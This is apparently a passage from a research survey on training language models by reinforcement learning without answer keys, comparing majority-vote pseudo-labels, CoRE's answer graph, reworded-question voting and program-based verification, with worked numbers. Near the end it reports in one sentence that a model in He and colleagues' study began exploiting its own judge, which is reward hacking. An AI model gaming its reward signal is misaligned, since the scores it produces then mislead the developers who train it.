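Wang and colleagues distinguished a wrong population majority from bad luck in sampling, but their method addresses only the bad luck. They pair a response that matches the vote with one that doesn't, and train the model to prefer the first. When the vote on a question is close, they give more weight to pairs the model already ranks in that order.

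This is cautious because a close vote changes the model less. Suppose the model's probability of ranking a pair as the vote does is 0.8 for one pair and 0.4 for another. The room for change is then 0.2 in the first pair and 0.6 in the second, so the average push is 0.4 with equal weights and 0.28 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Across five models and six tests, this method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. It can't help when a wrong answer wins the vote by a wide margin, because the vote then looks reliable.

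#### A graph of answers, reasoning and confidence

In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) try to recover correct answers that only a minority of samples give. They treat the samples as points in a network and connect two only if their final answers match. The connection is stronger if the two samples' reasoning uses similar words and if the model assigned high probability to both responses. They measure similarity from the text rather than from hidden states.

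Every sample starts with equal weight. The method then repeatedly increases the weight of samples strongly connected to the rest of the weighted group, until one group dominates. That group's answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each sample's reward depends on its connections to that group, and questions with a more cohesive group influence training more.

Since all samples start equal, larger groups have an advantage. Without the confidence term, a correct group of $n$ samples beats a wrong group of $m$ only if

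$$c_{\text{right}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the connections within a group. If 29 of 64 samples share the wrong answer and 22 the right one, the right group's connections have to be a third stronger. With 24 against 8, they have to be 3.3 times as strong. Similar wording alone can't achieve that, because the formula for similarity allows one group's connections to be at most twice as strong as another's. The right samples also have to be more confident, which may not be the case for a common misconception.

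Across 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. Its largest lead was 7.5 points, and it matched plain voting's accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps. On the three maths-specialised models, the graph without confidence gained 19.8 points, a confidence-weighted vote gained 20.4, and combining the two gained 21.6. Plain voting still did better in some cases, such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GPQA, where it scored 27.6% and CoRE scored 23.6%.

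#### Asking the question in other words

*Co-rewarding* (2025) lies between these methods and those that use outside evidence. It takes a vote on both the original question and a reworded version, and uses both in the reward. When researchers trained three Qwen models on MATH with ordinary majority voting, the accuracy of the vote eventually dropped sharply, but with rewording it stayed stable. Rewording can expose an answer that depended on the original wording, but a false belief can survive because the same model answers both versions.

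### Bringing in outside evidence

A program's output can contradict the model's answer no matter how many samples agree on it. In Liao and colleagues' method, a language model turns each sample's reasoning into a short Python program to verify it. If the program's output matches the sample's answer, the sample gets extra votes.

Giving verified samples more weight can let the right answer win even when most samples are wrong. In the earlier example, 20 samples might include nine with the wrong answer and seven with the right one. If one of the nine and five of the seven pass the check, and each verified sample counts as three votes, the right answer wins by 17 votes to 11.

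Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% on AIME 2024 with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning and 20.8% with the check. On MATH-500, its score rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. Across five models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, the average gain over three tests ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points.

These gains are modest, partly because the program tests the calculation better than the interpretation of the problem. In the bike-trip problem, a program that copies the reasoning behind the wrong answer of 40 also prints 40, so that answer passes unless the verifier detects the missing stop.

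Checking works best when the question itself defines a correct answer. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions without an answer key, but it could recalculate each expression and compare the result with the target. Reward accuracy dipped after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit its own judge, and then recovered, while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts, so the method depends on the model's ability to carry out the check, even when the check is easy.
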